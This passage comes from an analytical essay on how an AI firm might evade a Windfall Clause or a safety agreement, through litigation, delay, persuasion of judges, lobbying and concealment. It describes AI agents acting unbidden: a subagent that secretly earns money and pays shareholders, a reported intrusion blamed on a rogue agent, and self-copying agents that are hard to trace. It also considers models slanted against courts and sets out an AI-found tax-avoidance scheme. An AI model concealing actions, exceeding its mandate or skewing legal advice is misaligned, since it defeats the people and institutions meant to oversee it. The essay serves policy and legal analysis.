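The legal scholar Marc Galanter started the modern research on this question with his 1974 essay *Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead*. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, consider it perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society. Galanter's *Afterword*, in the same collection, restates the essay's central distinction between "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who fight many similar cases over time.

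Repeat players are usually richer, but Galanter thought that much of their advantage came from being able to settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. A firm bound by a Windfall Clause could do the same. The clause's drafters hoped that small early payments would get the firm used to paying, but the firm could also dispute those payments to seek a narrow reading of the contract before the large sums fell due.

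Most tests of Galanter's idea find that the stronger side has an advantage, though often a modest one. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, sampled 5,904 cases from sixteen American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties tended to win more, especially the larger government bodies, but their advantage was "rather small". *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead Over Time*, which covers the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988, reports a much larger advantage for well-organised repeat players.

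Two other studies found that wealth gave litigants no consistent advantage. Khan (2015), in *‘To Have and Have Not’*, had data on the actual wealth of litigants in early civil district courts, which most researchers lack. Repeat players tended to be wealthier, but outcomes were independent of wealth and depended more on the type of case. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* found that success rates at the US Supreme Court varied widely between kinds of litigant but did not consistently favour the better resourced. The Court's changing ideology appeared to matter more.

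Money buys better lawyers, among other things. Nelson and Epstein's *Human Capital in Court* compared the results of experienced Supreme Court advocates with those the same lawyers would have obtained as novices, and found that experience made them significantly more likely to win. Szmer, Songer and Bowie's *Party Capability and the US Courts of Appeals* (2016) combined case data from 1997 to 2002 with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges, and found that the "haves" did hire better lawyers, who added to their success. But it counted experience on a logarithmic scale, because earlier work suggested that each additional case teaches a lawyer less than the last. That pattern fits West's expectation better than Leike's.

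The same study supports Bova's suggestion that a state would make a useful ally. The federal government's lawyers had appeared in an average of 57 earlier appeals, compared with 11 for multinational companies' lawyers. Other parties with resources also had an advantage, but a smaller one than the government's. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* summarises earlier research in which governments generally did better than businesses, and businesses did better than individuals. A firm would therefore have less of an advantage in court against a determined state than against a charity.

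The merits of a case also affect its outcome. Osborne found in *Courts as Casinos?* that litigants and their lawyers could predict civil awards well before trial, and that awards rose with medical costs and property damage. If spending decided cases regardless of the facts, awards would not follow losses so closely.

None of these researchers measured how much each side spent, so their results do not yield a value for *a*. As a rough guide, if outspending an opponent ten to one raises the richer side's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, *a* is about 0.09. A 60% chance implies about 0.18, and a 75% chance about 0.48. A "rather small" advantage suggests a figure towards the bottom of that range, although the spending gap in those cases might have been far from ten to one.

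The studies may also understate what wealth can do. Cases reach an appeals court only if neither side drops or settles them, and Galanter expected the rich to gain much of their advantage before that point, by deterring claims and forcing cheap settlements. But a distributor whose whole purpose is to collect the money would be harder to deter than an ordinary claimant. *A Classic at 25*, a critical review of this research, also objects that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing is important to litigation. These findings all come from ordinary disparities, so applying them to disparities of thousands to one, let alone a million to one, is guesswork.

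### Better arguments and real gaps

A firm with a better argument can persuade a court to prefer its reading of a disputed text. It could do better by finding a real gap in the contract or in the law around it, which would change the merits of the case. The correct reading would then favour the firm, and an honest judge who understood it would say so.

In the contest formula, a gap might turn the firm's merit odds from 1 to 9 into 9 to 1. With *a* at 0.2, a distributor would then have to outspend the firm by about 3.5 billion to one to regain its old 90% chance of winning. Money spent on finding a gap can therefore be worth far more than money spent on advocacy.

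This partly justifies Leike's ratio. He describes a "multi-trillion dollar search for loopholes", and the drafting budget is the right comparison for the firm's later spending on that search, because the text stays as the drafters left it. Ngo's reply is weak here because the distributor's lawyers can't fill a gap after the firm has found it. West's reply is stronger because a fifty-page contract contains a limited number of gaps, and once the firm has checked every clause against every relevant law, spending another trillion dollars on the search finds nothing.

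Large gaps can survive for a long time in very public texts. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes a 2017 crisis in Australia over a constitutional rule that had barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. Foreign citizenship laws had made some members dual citizens, and no one had worked through the consequences. After the discovery, the Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat and the government's majority was under threat. The crisis took about 18 months to resolve. No new statute had caused it. The rule had always been public, but its effect depended on other countries' laws, and few people had reason to trace how they interacted.

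Sadler and Sherburn tested whether AI could find problems of this sort. Volunteer lawyers took real statutes and made small changes that looked harmless but stopped the law from working, such as narrowing a definition so that it no longer covered conduct the law was supposed to forbid. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to build. The researchers gave six AI models the original and altered texts and asked them to find serious flaws. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, and the weakest succeeded less than 2% of the time. The lawyers had shortened the statutes to fit the models' limits, which probably made the task easier. But each puzzle had only one accepted answer, whereas a firm searching a real contract could use any gap that worked.

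Models did better on tax. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 known American tax-avoidance strategies, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Each model was given the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert graded the plans. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 that worked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 7.

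One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new, as a thorough search found no earlier description of it. A taxpayer joins an investment fund that buys two opposite bets, one of which must lose as much as the other gains. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund, so most of the tax loss goes to the taxpayer. The other investors then put in more money, and when the fund sells the winning bet later the same year, most of the taxable gain goes to them. Congress's rule against this sort of trick does not cover it because both sales fall in the same tax year.

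Newer models were poor at recognising plans that fail. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors changed one step in each of their 36 known strategies so that it would not work, and Claude Sonnet 4 still rated 20 of the broken versions as viable. OpenAI's o3 did so for 12. "Viable" here means that the plan has a reasonable legal basis, which may be enough to avoid penalties even if the plan would fail in court. A clever argument can meet that standard without revealing a real gap in the law. On this evidence, models could generate candidates but could not reliably tell which ones a court would accept. A firm using such models would still have needed experts to sort the results, though it could easily have afforded them.

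The models in both tests date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The scores are better read as a lower bound on what a firm could do in late 2026 than as an estimate of it, and they are an even weaker guide to what a firm with transformative AI could do.

Other methods don't depend on a language model's judgement. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated tax law into a formal language and used planning software to search it for profitable sequences of actions. Translating a whole tax code would be enormously expensive, but a single contract is short enough that its drafters could afford to test it this way before anyone signed. However, they could not test it against the systems of 2060 or against future laws.

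*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI all the world's financial information and laws and tells it to make the maximum profit legally. Schneier expects it to find many new tricks, some of them "simply beyond human comprehension". Such a trick might work well against a regulator who never notices it. It is less useful to a firm in court, where the firm has to explain to a judge why it owes nothing, and an argument that no human can follow is unlikely to persuade the judge. Kolt notes, though, that some American federal judges already use AI to research and draft opinions. If judges came to rely on AI to understand difficult arguments, incomprehensible ones might have a better chance.

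The distributor might also have good AI. If its systems were about as good as the firm's, they would help it answer bad arguments, and the firm's legal budget would be worth less. The firm could prevent this by keeping its best systems to itself.

### Outlasting the case

A viable but wrong argument can still be very useful, because it takes time to defeat. The American government's antitrust case against IBM is a famous example of how long that can take.

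The Justice Department sued IBM on 17 January 1969, in the last days of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. The trial did not open until May 1975, and the government took about three years to present its evidence before IBM began its defence. The trial was still under way on 8 January 1982, when William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division under Ronald Reagan, dropped the case as "without merit". By then the transcript ran to more than 100,000 pages, and five presidents had held office since the case began.

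IBM kept fighting until the government was run by people who no longer wanted to sue, so no court ever decided whether the original complaint was right. The case suggests that even a claimant with a state's resources can be outlasted, since the United States was far richer than IBM throughout. But it doesn't show that IBM used delay to escape a strong claim. The government's case was slow and sprawling, and Baxter may have been right that it lacked merit. The suit may also have changed IBM's behavior without a verdict. In June 1969, IBM announced that it would start selling software and services separately from its machines, a decision that many historians link in part to the suit.

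A claim under a Windfall Clause should be much quicker. To prove that IBM had a monopoly, the government first had to define the market, which the parties could argue about for years. A distributor would only have to apply the Clause's formula. The firm could still dispute which subsidiaries' profits counted, or when it had earned them, and appeal each ruling.

While IBM's trial dragged on, minicomputers and then personal computers changed the industry and weakened IBM's hold on it, so the government's case became less urgent. A firm with transformative AI might instead grow more powerful during a trial, and it would then be harder to confront by the time the court ruled.

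Suppose the firm and the distributor start with equal resources, and the firm's relative resources double every year. The firm has four times as much to spend as its opponent after a two-year case, 32 times as much after five years, and 8,192 times as much after thirteen, the length of the IBM case. With merit odds of 1 to 9 and *a* at 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 13% after two years, 18% after five and 40% after thirteen. The thirteen-year figure is close to impossible for a firm that is already very large, since profits that started at 1% of world output would exceed total world output after seven doublings. Over the more plausible periods, the effect on the trial itself is modest. The greater danger is that officials who would have enforced a judgment without difficulty at the start of the case will depend on the firm by the time the judgment arrives.

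A firm can profit from delay even if it is certain to lose the case and obey the ruling. Suppose it withholds $488 billion for five years and earns 30% a year on the money, while the court eventually adds interest at 5%. The firm then owes about $623 billion and has $1.8 trillion, which leaves it almost $1.2 trillion ahead. Ordinary interest rates are a weak deterrent because a fast-growing firm is likely to earn unusually high returns on its cash.

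Galanter counted the ability to withstand delay among the advantages of the "haves". Wheeler and his co-authors noted that many such advantages belong to defendants of any kind, because the claimant has to extract what the defendant already holds. Even rich creditors often accept less than they are owed from small debtors who refuse to give in. A firm that owes a windfall would have both the debtor's advantages and those of wealth.

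Waiting helps the distributor in one way, because a larger claim is easier to borrow against. If the firm withholds every year's payment, the claim reaches $2.4 trillion after five years, before interest. A ruling on the first year's payment would also settle most of the arguments about the later ones.

A rival firm suing over a safety agreement gets no such benefit. If the disputed training run takes three months and the lawsuit takes two years, the defendant will have finished the system, and perhaps used it to build the next one, long before the judge rules.

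## Influencing judges, witnesses and lawmakers

A firm that expects to lose a fair hearing could try to influence the people who run it, or get the law changed before they rule. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about bribes and threats, but much influence on officials is lawful, and courts could not work without some of it.

### Advocacy and improper influence

A lawyer who argues a case is trying to influence the judge. This is proper because the lawyer offers reasons that bear on the case and that the other side can see and answer. Influence becomes improper when it gives the judge a personal reason to favour one side, or when the other side cannot see and answer it.

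A bribe is improper because it is secret and gives the judge a personal reason to favor the firm. A threat is improper even if the firm makes it in public, because a frightened judge also has a personal reason to give in. An honest brief is ordinary advocacy, even if an AI wrote it and it is brilliant, because opposing lawyers can read it and reply.

A message tailored to one judge's psychology is harder to classify. Advocates have always studied their judges, and nobody objects to a brief that opens with the judge's own past rulings. But suppose the firm's AI analyses everything a judge has written and finds that she trusts arguments phrased the way her old mentor phrased them. The distributor can see the words in the brief, but it doesn't know why the firm chose them, so it can't respond to what makes the brief persuasive. This tactic is improper by the definition above, though a court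 could hardly enforce a rule against it, because the brief would look like any other. A message sent privately would be easy to classify, because judges have a duty to avoid "ex parte" communication, which is contact with one side without the other's knowledge.

Lawmakers, unlike judges, may meet interested parties in private and need not hear both sides. A firm may lobby them and spend money to elect candidates who favor it, although it may not pay for a vote. So a firm could lawfully help to elect a legislature that cancels its debt before a court hears the case. Whether this damages the rule of law depends partly on the statute. A statute that reformed all charitable pledges could meet Lon Fuller's requirement that laws be general, but one written to release a single firm would not.

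### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI against skilled human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

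The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later made a second attempt, after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in participants' ratings, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
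|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy mattered much less, because participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

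In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to fundraisers from a company that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

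### Would it work on a judge?

Participants in these experiments heard from one persuader, with no one arguing the other side. A judge hears both sides, so the distributor can answer the firm's AI with its own. Courts also limit the length of briefs and the time for oral argument, and the AI's lead in the experiments disappeared when researchers placed similar limits on it. The opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to point out false claims. The judge can take weeks to check those claims, and must then give reasons that a higher court can review.

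These safeguards have gaps. The AI still led by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less, so expertise alone may not protect a judge. Appeal courts also tend to accept a trial judge's findings of fact. If a clever argument misleads a judge about which witness to believe, an appeal may not correct the mistake.

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The odds of a change of mind were therefore 1.8 to 2.9 times as high with the AI. If an AI raised the odds of winning in court by the same factor, a firm whose human lawyers would win 10% of the time would win roughly 17% to 25% of the time. Even at the higher figure, the distributor would still win about three times in four. This estimate favors the firm because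 it assumes that judges are as easy to move as survey participants and that the distributor has no AI of its own.

The experiments offer little support for the fear that an AI would persuade people by tailoring its arguments to their psychology. The AI was instructed to change opinions simply by providing information, and human persuaders who relied on stories or on their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. But the persuaders and participants were strangers, so the study does not show what an AI could do with years of a judge's private messages. It also did not test spoken argument in a courtroom, where Hackenburg and colleagues think rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more.

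Witnesses and officials are easier targets than judges. A former employee deciding whether to testify may discuss the decision repeatedly with an assistant that the firm makes. Nobody from the other side takes part in these conversations, and the employee never has to publish reasons for the decision. This situation is much closer to the experiments than a trial is, although someone whose career is at stake may be harder to persuade than someone deciding what to do with £1.

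### Courts that use a litigant's AI

Judges and their clerks have private conversations with AI too. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions. The figures are approximate because so few judges replied, and only six of the replies came from appeals judges.

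About 29% of the judges had used ChatGPT for work, most of them rarely. OpenAI was then defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit in federal court, so some federal judges were using the product of a company that had a case before one of their colleagues. This doesn't show that anyone consulted ChatGPT about that case. A judge may also depend on an AI developer without realising it. The most popular tool in the survey was the AI search built into Westlaw, a legal research service, and Kolt expects most legal AI to run on a handful of underlying models.

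A firm in this position could train its model to prefer readings of the law that help it, but training the model to leave out relevant precedents might work better. A judge who receives ten precedents is unlikely to notice that an eleventh is missing. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for judges, calls the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it "automation bias". If the firm can read the judge's questions, it may also learn which of its arguments the judge doubts. A court that can no longer manage its caseload without the firm's system also has a reason to avoid conflict with the firm.

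The distributor's lawyers face the same risk if they rent the firm's model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. That would give developers power over a dispute even if both sides had equal access to the models. If a model wrote slightly weaker briefs against its maker, the difference would be hard to detect.

These are possibilities, and no developer is known to have done this to a court. Accidents show how easily unchecked material gets through. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a Californian appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. One judge in the federal survey said a clerk had asked an AI for a legal memo out of curiosity, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

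Kolt also worries about a "legal monoculture". If the same underlying model helps draft a statute and helps a judge interpret it, the model's values and mistakes enter the law twice. A Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will do so nationally. Kolt notes that an AI system that helps make law could soften the rules that apply to itself. A bound firm might benefit in the same way if its model helped write the legal definition of profit.

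Current rules deal mainly with accidental errors and leaks of confidential data. The federal courts gave judges interim guidance on AI in July 2025. According to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they verify its output and asks them to consider disclosing its use. The letter mentions no rule about AI tools made by a party to the case, whereas a federal judge who owns even one share in a party must normally step aside.

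The courts never published the guidance, and the judge who leads their AI task force expects more guidance within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, a federal judge explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). About a quarter of the surveyed judges had no official policy for their staff. A separate effort to write formal court rules for AI was close to being shelved in early November, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

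New York's state courts go further by restricting judges and staff to a list of specified AI programs, as *A Code of Artificial Conduct* explains. A court that controls such a list can remove a litigant's product from it, as long as the court has an alternative, such as a rival's model or one under public control.

### Changing the law before the ruling

A firm that could not win in court could ask a legislature to cancel the debt. The US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, but courts allow exceptions, and the ban does not apply to Congress. Congress has also ended lawsuits already under way. In 2008 it gave telephone companies immunity from claims that they had helped the government carry out surveillance without warrants. A less conspicuous law could have much the same effect by capping damages or shortening the deadline for filing a claim.

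People in the AI industry already spend heavily on American elections. The law most in dispute is a proposed national system of AI regulation that would override state rules, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants a light-touch national system. Federal filings show that it received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee raised came from Anthropic, itself a leading AI company.

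NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the two networks' results in the congressional elections of November 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

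Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first big target. He lost his primary in June, but his defeat did not repeal the law. Public First had spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him.

Leading the Future's success rate is high mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The losers included Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whom industry-linked committees had supported with $4.8 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* describes Democrats who campaigned against the industry and its donors. Two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's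 Scott Wiener, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. But Democrats did well across the country, so Republicans backed by AI money might have lost anyway.

Election results also don't show whether lawmakers were deterred from proposing bills. The head of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. If that works, lawmakers won't propose the bills, and the network won't need to oppose them in elections.

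A firm with a windfall could spend far more than anyone did in 2026. One percent of the $488 billion it would owe in the 2060 example is almost $4.9 billion, about eleven times what Elon Musk spent on the 2026 elections. The backlash in 2026 suggests that conspicuous spending can hurt the candidates it is meant to help. A fund due to receive $488 billion for the public good would also have many natural allies, but they would need money too. In 2026, much of the money spent in support of regulation came from a rival AI company, and a firm that had outgrown its rivals would not face that kind of opposition.

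### Which protections become weaker

Corruption used to require approaching people one at a time, and each approach was risky. If every attempted bribe has a 5% chance of coming to light, a firm that tries to bribe twenty officials has a 64% chance of being exposed. A firm that slants a widely used model can reach all its users with one change. It runs a different risk of exposure, because outsiders can test the model with thousands of questions and an employee may reveal what the firm did.

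This change weakens recusal the most, in which a judge with a conflict of interest hands the case to another judge. If every judge relies on the same system, there may be no one without the conflict to take over. American courts already have a "rule of necessity", which lets judges hear a case if every possible replacement has the same conflict. The Supreme Court applied it in 1980 to a dispute over judges' own pay.

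Appeals lose much of their value if the higher court uses the same model as the trial court. Suppose a trial judge and three appeal judges each have a 10% chance of getting a point wrong, independently of one another. The chance that the trial judge and at least two of the appeal judges get it wrong is about 0.3%. If all four accept the answer of one model that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is 10%. With real judges, the risk would fall somewhere in between, because they read the briefs and the opposing lawyers will challenge a bad answer.

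Juries should be harder to influence. A firm doesn't learn who the jurors are until just before the trial, so it has little time to reach them. It could try to persuade the whole public in advance, but if opinions drift back as they did in Hackenburg's follow-up, it would have to keep repeating the effort. The main risk is that a juror ignores the judge's instructions and asks a chatbot about the case, since the chatbot may belong to one of the parties.

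Having several jurisdictions helps because the firm has to win over each of them separately. The national law that Leading the Future wants would remove some of this protection within the United States, because a firm that wanted weaker rules would have to persuade one legislature instead of fifty-one. There are still respectable arguments for a single set of rules, and Congress might choose strict ones. The firm would take longer to influence foreign courts, especially if they used another developer's models, but those courts can help the distributor only if the firm has assets in their territory to seize.

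## Concealing a breach

A firm that keeps its breach secret does not need to win a lawsuit or sway a judge, because nobody sues it. Concealment works by keeping others from proving the breach, which is the first step in enforcement.

### What the claimant has to prove

A claimant must prove that something triggered the duty, that the firm did not perform it, and that the firm is responsible. A distributor under a Windfall Clause can see that no money has arrived, but it may not know that the firm's profits were high enough for any to be due. A rival under a safety agreement may see neither the event that requires a safety test nor the firm's decision to skip the test.

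Suppose the claimant has a 90% chance of establishing each of these facts. It then has a 73% chance of proving the breach. If the other two links of the chain also stand at 90% each, the whole chain holds 59% of the time. For the firm that owes $500 billion and faces a $600 billion judgment, the expected sanction falls to about $354 billion, so it can expect to gain about $146 billion by breaching.

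In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, and once an American lawsuit is under way, the claimant can demand the firm's internal documents. But since 2007, US federal courts have dismissed complaints that don't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and anyone who alleges fraud has to give specifics. Concealment therefore works best before a lawsuit starts, because if the firm hides every sign of a breach, the claimant won't have the facts it needs to get access to the firm's files.

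### Money that never passes through the firm

In *Law-Following AI 3*, a 2022 post, Cullen O'Keefe imagines two leading AI firms, X and Y, considering an agreement to split the profits from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people can) if both adopt the same minimum safety measures. The agreement would give them less reason to race. X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a subagent that earns money in secret and posts cheques straight to Y's shareholders, as a "pseudo-dividend". O'Keefe thinks X would struggle to reach this money even if X found out, because it might never pass through Y. He concludes that such worries make the firms unlikely to strike the deal.

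Existing law has an answer to each step of this scheme, as long as X knows the relevant fact.

| What happens | What X doesn't know | Law that would help X if it knew |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent earns money through a company with no visible link to Y | Y's system runs the business | Agency law, which generally gives a principal the profits its agent makes from the work; courts can also look behind a sham company |
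| Y reports its profits without this money | Y's true profits | Contract law, including the duty not to defeat the purpose of a deal; fraud, if Y's managers knew |
| The subagent pays Y's shareholders | The cheques are a share of Y's profits | The law of fraudulent transfers, which lets creditors recover assets that a debtor gave away to keep them out of reach |
| Years go by | X has a claim, and a deadline for bringing it | Rules that extend the deadline when the defendant hid the claim |

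Agency law assumes the agent is a person, which an AI system is not. This may matter little here, since a court that regarded the subagent as Y's tool would probably conclude that the money it earned was Y's. Recovering the cheques from many thousands of shareholders would be slow and expensive, but if the contract counts the subagent's earnings as part of Y's profits, X can claim its share from anything Y owns instead. O'Keefe's worry about recovering the money is therefore serious mainly if Y has few other assets.

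Posting cheques to Y's shareholders would also be hard to conceal, because banks would process the payments, shareholders would ask their accountants about them, and the list of recipients would match Y's share register. A more careful subagent could instead use its earnings to buy Y's shares on the open market. This would raise the share price, which the agent's objective rewards, and the buyer would look like any other investor.

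Suppose X is entitled to half of Y's profits, and each year Y earns $100 billion openly and $40 billion through the subagent. Y pays X $50 billion a year when it owes $70 billion, and its books look in order. But Y has to hide the subagent's profits every year. If X has a 20% chance of finding out in any one year, Y has about an 11% chance of keeping the secret for ten years. If X finds out in the tenth year, and the court extends the deadline for the older claims, Y owes $200 billion at once.

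### Secrecy, concealment and ignorance

X may be unable to see what Y is doing even though Y is behaving lawfully. Companies may keep trade secrets, and a private company need not publish most of what a listed one must. Y does nothing wrong by keeping its systems and accounts closed unless X has bargained for a right to inspect them. This secrecy makes a breach easier to hide, but it is not evidence of one.

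But if Y's managers know that the subagent's profits belong in the accounts and deliberately leave them out, they risk a fraud claim, punitive damages and perhaps prison. They also create evidence, because they have to discuss the concealment with each other.

In O'Keefe's example, the managers need not have ordered the scheme. An agent told only to raise the share price might devise the subagent and the secret payments by itself. Y would still owe X the money, because liability for breach of contract does not generally depend on fault. The managers' state of mind matters much more for fraud and most serious crimes. If they did not know about the scheme, and the law does not recognise an AI system as having a guilty mind, a court may have no one to convict. X may then recover its debt without the extra penalty that would deter the next attempt.

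Y might also not know what its systems did. It would then have nothing to disclose, and if it kept no records, X's lawyers would find nothing in its files. Investigators can sometimes learn why a system acted by reading the reasoning it wrote out as it worked, but that reasoning may become harder to read or less reliable as systems change. But under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The doctrine covers a manager who suspects a scheme and tells the engineers not to look, but it is less likely to cover a firm that just bought too little monitoring.

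These situations can turn into one another. For example, a firm may not know at first that its agent did something without being ordered to. If its managers find out and then leave the act out of a report the firm owes to a counterparty, they are concealing it.

### Whose agent was it?

When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems, it suspected an autonomous AI agent. It did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward the following week, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). A victim with thorough evidence of harm can therefore be unable to sue because it does not know who is responsible.

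*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls connecting an AI's action to a human principal "thin" identification, and illustrates its difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs record that one agent approved the route, under a name and build number nobody recognises. The open-source agents stopped running months ago, and every company involved says its own system behaved properly.

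An employee who commits a crime has a physical body, a name and a work history that investigators can start from, but an AI agent has none of these. It may run for a few minutes and then disappear. It may share its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with thousands of other agents that work for other people. It may also run for years while its owner replaces its model, instructions and memory one by one. When it copies itself, the copies may keep all of its memory or only part of it. Agents built by different companies also work together, so even a complete record may not show which one made the decision.

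Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who uses AI agents risks liability for them, and so would prefer, other things being equal, that the agents' acts were hard to trace. Companies already hide behind chains of subsidiaries, but setting up each subsidiary takes some paperwork, while starting a new instance of a model takes almost none.

Once X has traced the subagent to Y, employment law offers a rough guide to who is responsible. American employers are generally liable for what employees do as part of their work, but not for independent conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. A defence that the agent acted independently looks weak here, because Y told the agent to enrich the shareholders and the scheme did so. If the managers discovered the payments and let them continue, a court could hold that they had ratified the agent's acts, meaning they adopted them as Y's own. An employer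 can also be liable for careless supervision, even when the employee's act was outside the job. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, took a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told the Associated Press.

Arbel and colleagues consider thin identification necessary but insufficient. They also want the law to punish and reward AI agents directly, which requires "thick" identification, or sorting AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. They compare the alternative to blaming Anna for everything her twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. Thick identification may be the harder problem, but X could largely ignore it, because to get money from Y it only has to show that the subagent was Y's.

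Their remedy is the "A-corp", a registered company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, but its acts would have no legal effect without a secure digital certificate. If the law required AI agents to hold their assets this way, Y's subagent could not lawfully build up a fortune without a public record leading to its owners. A subagent trying to stay hidden would not register, and might pay a human to hold the money for it. Relying on a human would make the scheme riskier, because the human could talk, steal the money or be unable to explain it to a bank. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, so they want the law to enforce it at points that agents can't easily avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power.

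### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company using software to hide a breach. In 2006, its engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, and still perform as the company wanted. They wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as how the steering wheel moved. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. When some of the engineers objected, a manager told them to carry on and not to get caught, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its guilty plea.

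The cars went on sale in the United States in 2008, and regulators approved them year after year. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. The group expected American diesels to do well and hoped to present them as an example to Europe. The engineers put portable equipment in the back of three cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed tests in the state regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit.

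The engineers published their results in May 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. California's regulator kept testing. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the cheating, against his superiors' instructions. The company formally admitted it on 3 September, and the Environmental Protection Agency announced it on 18 September.

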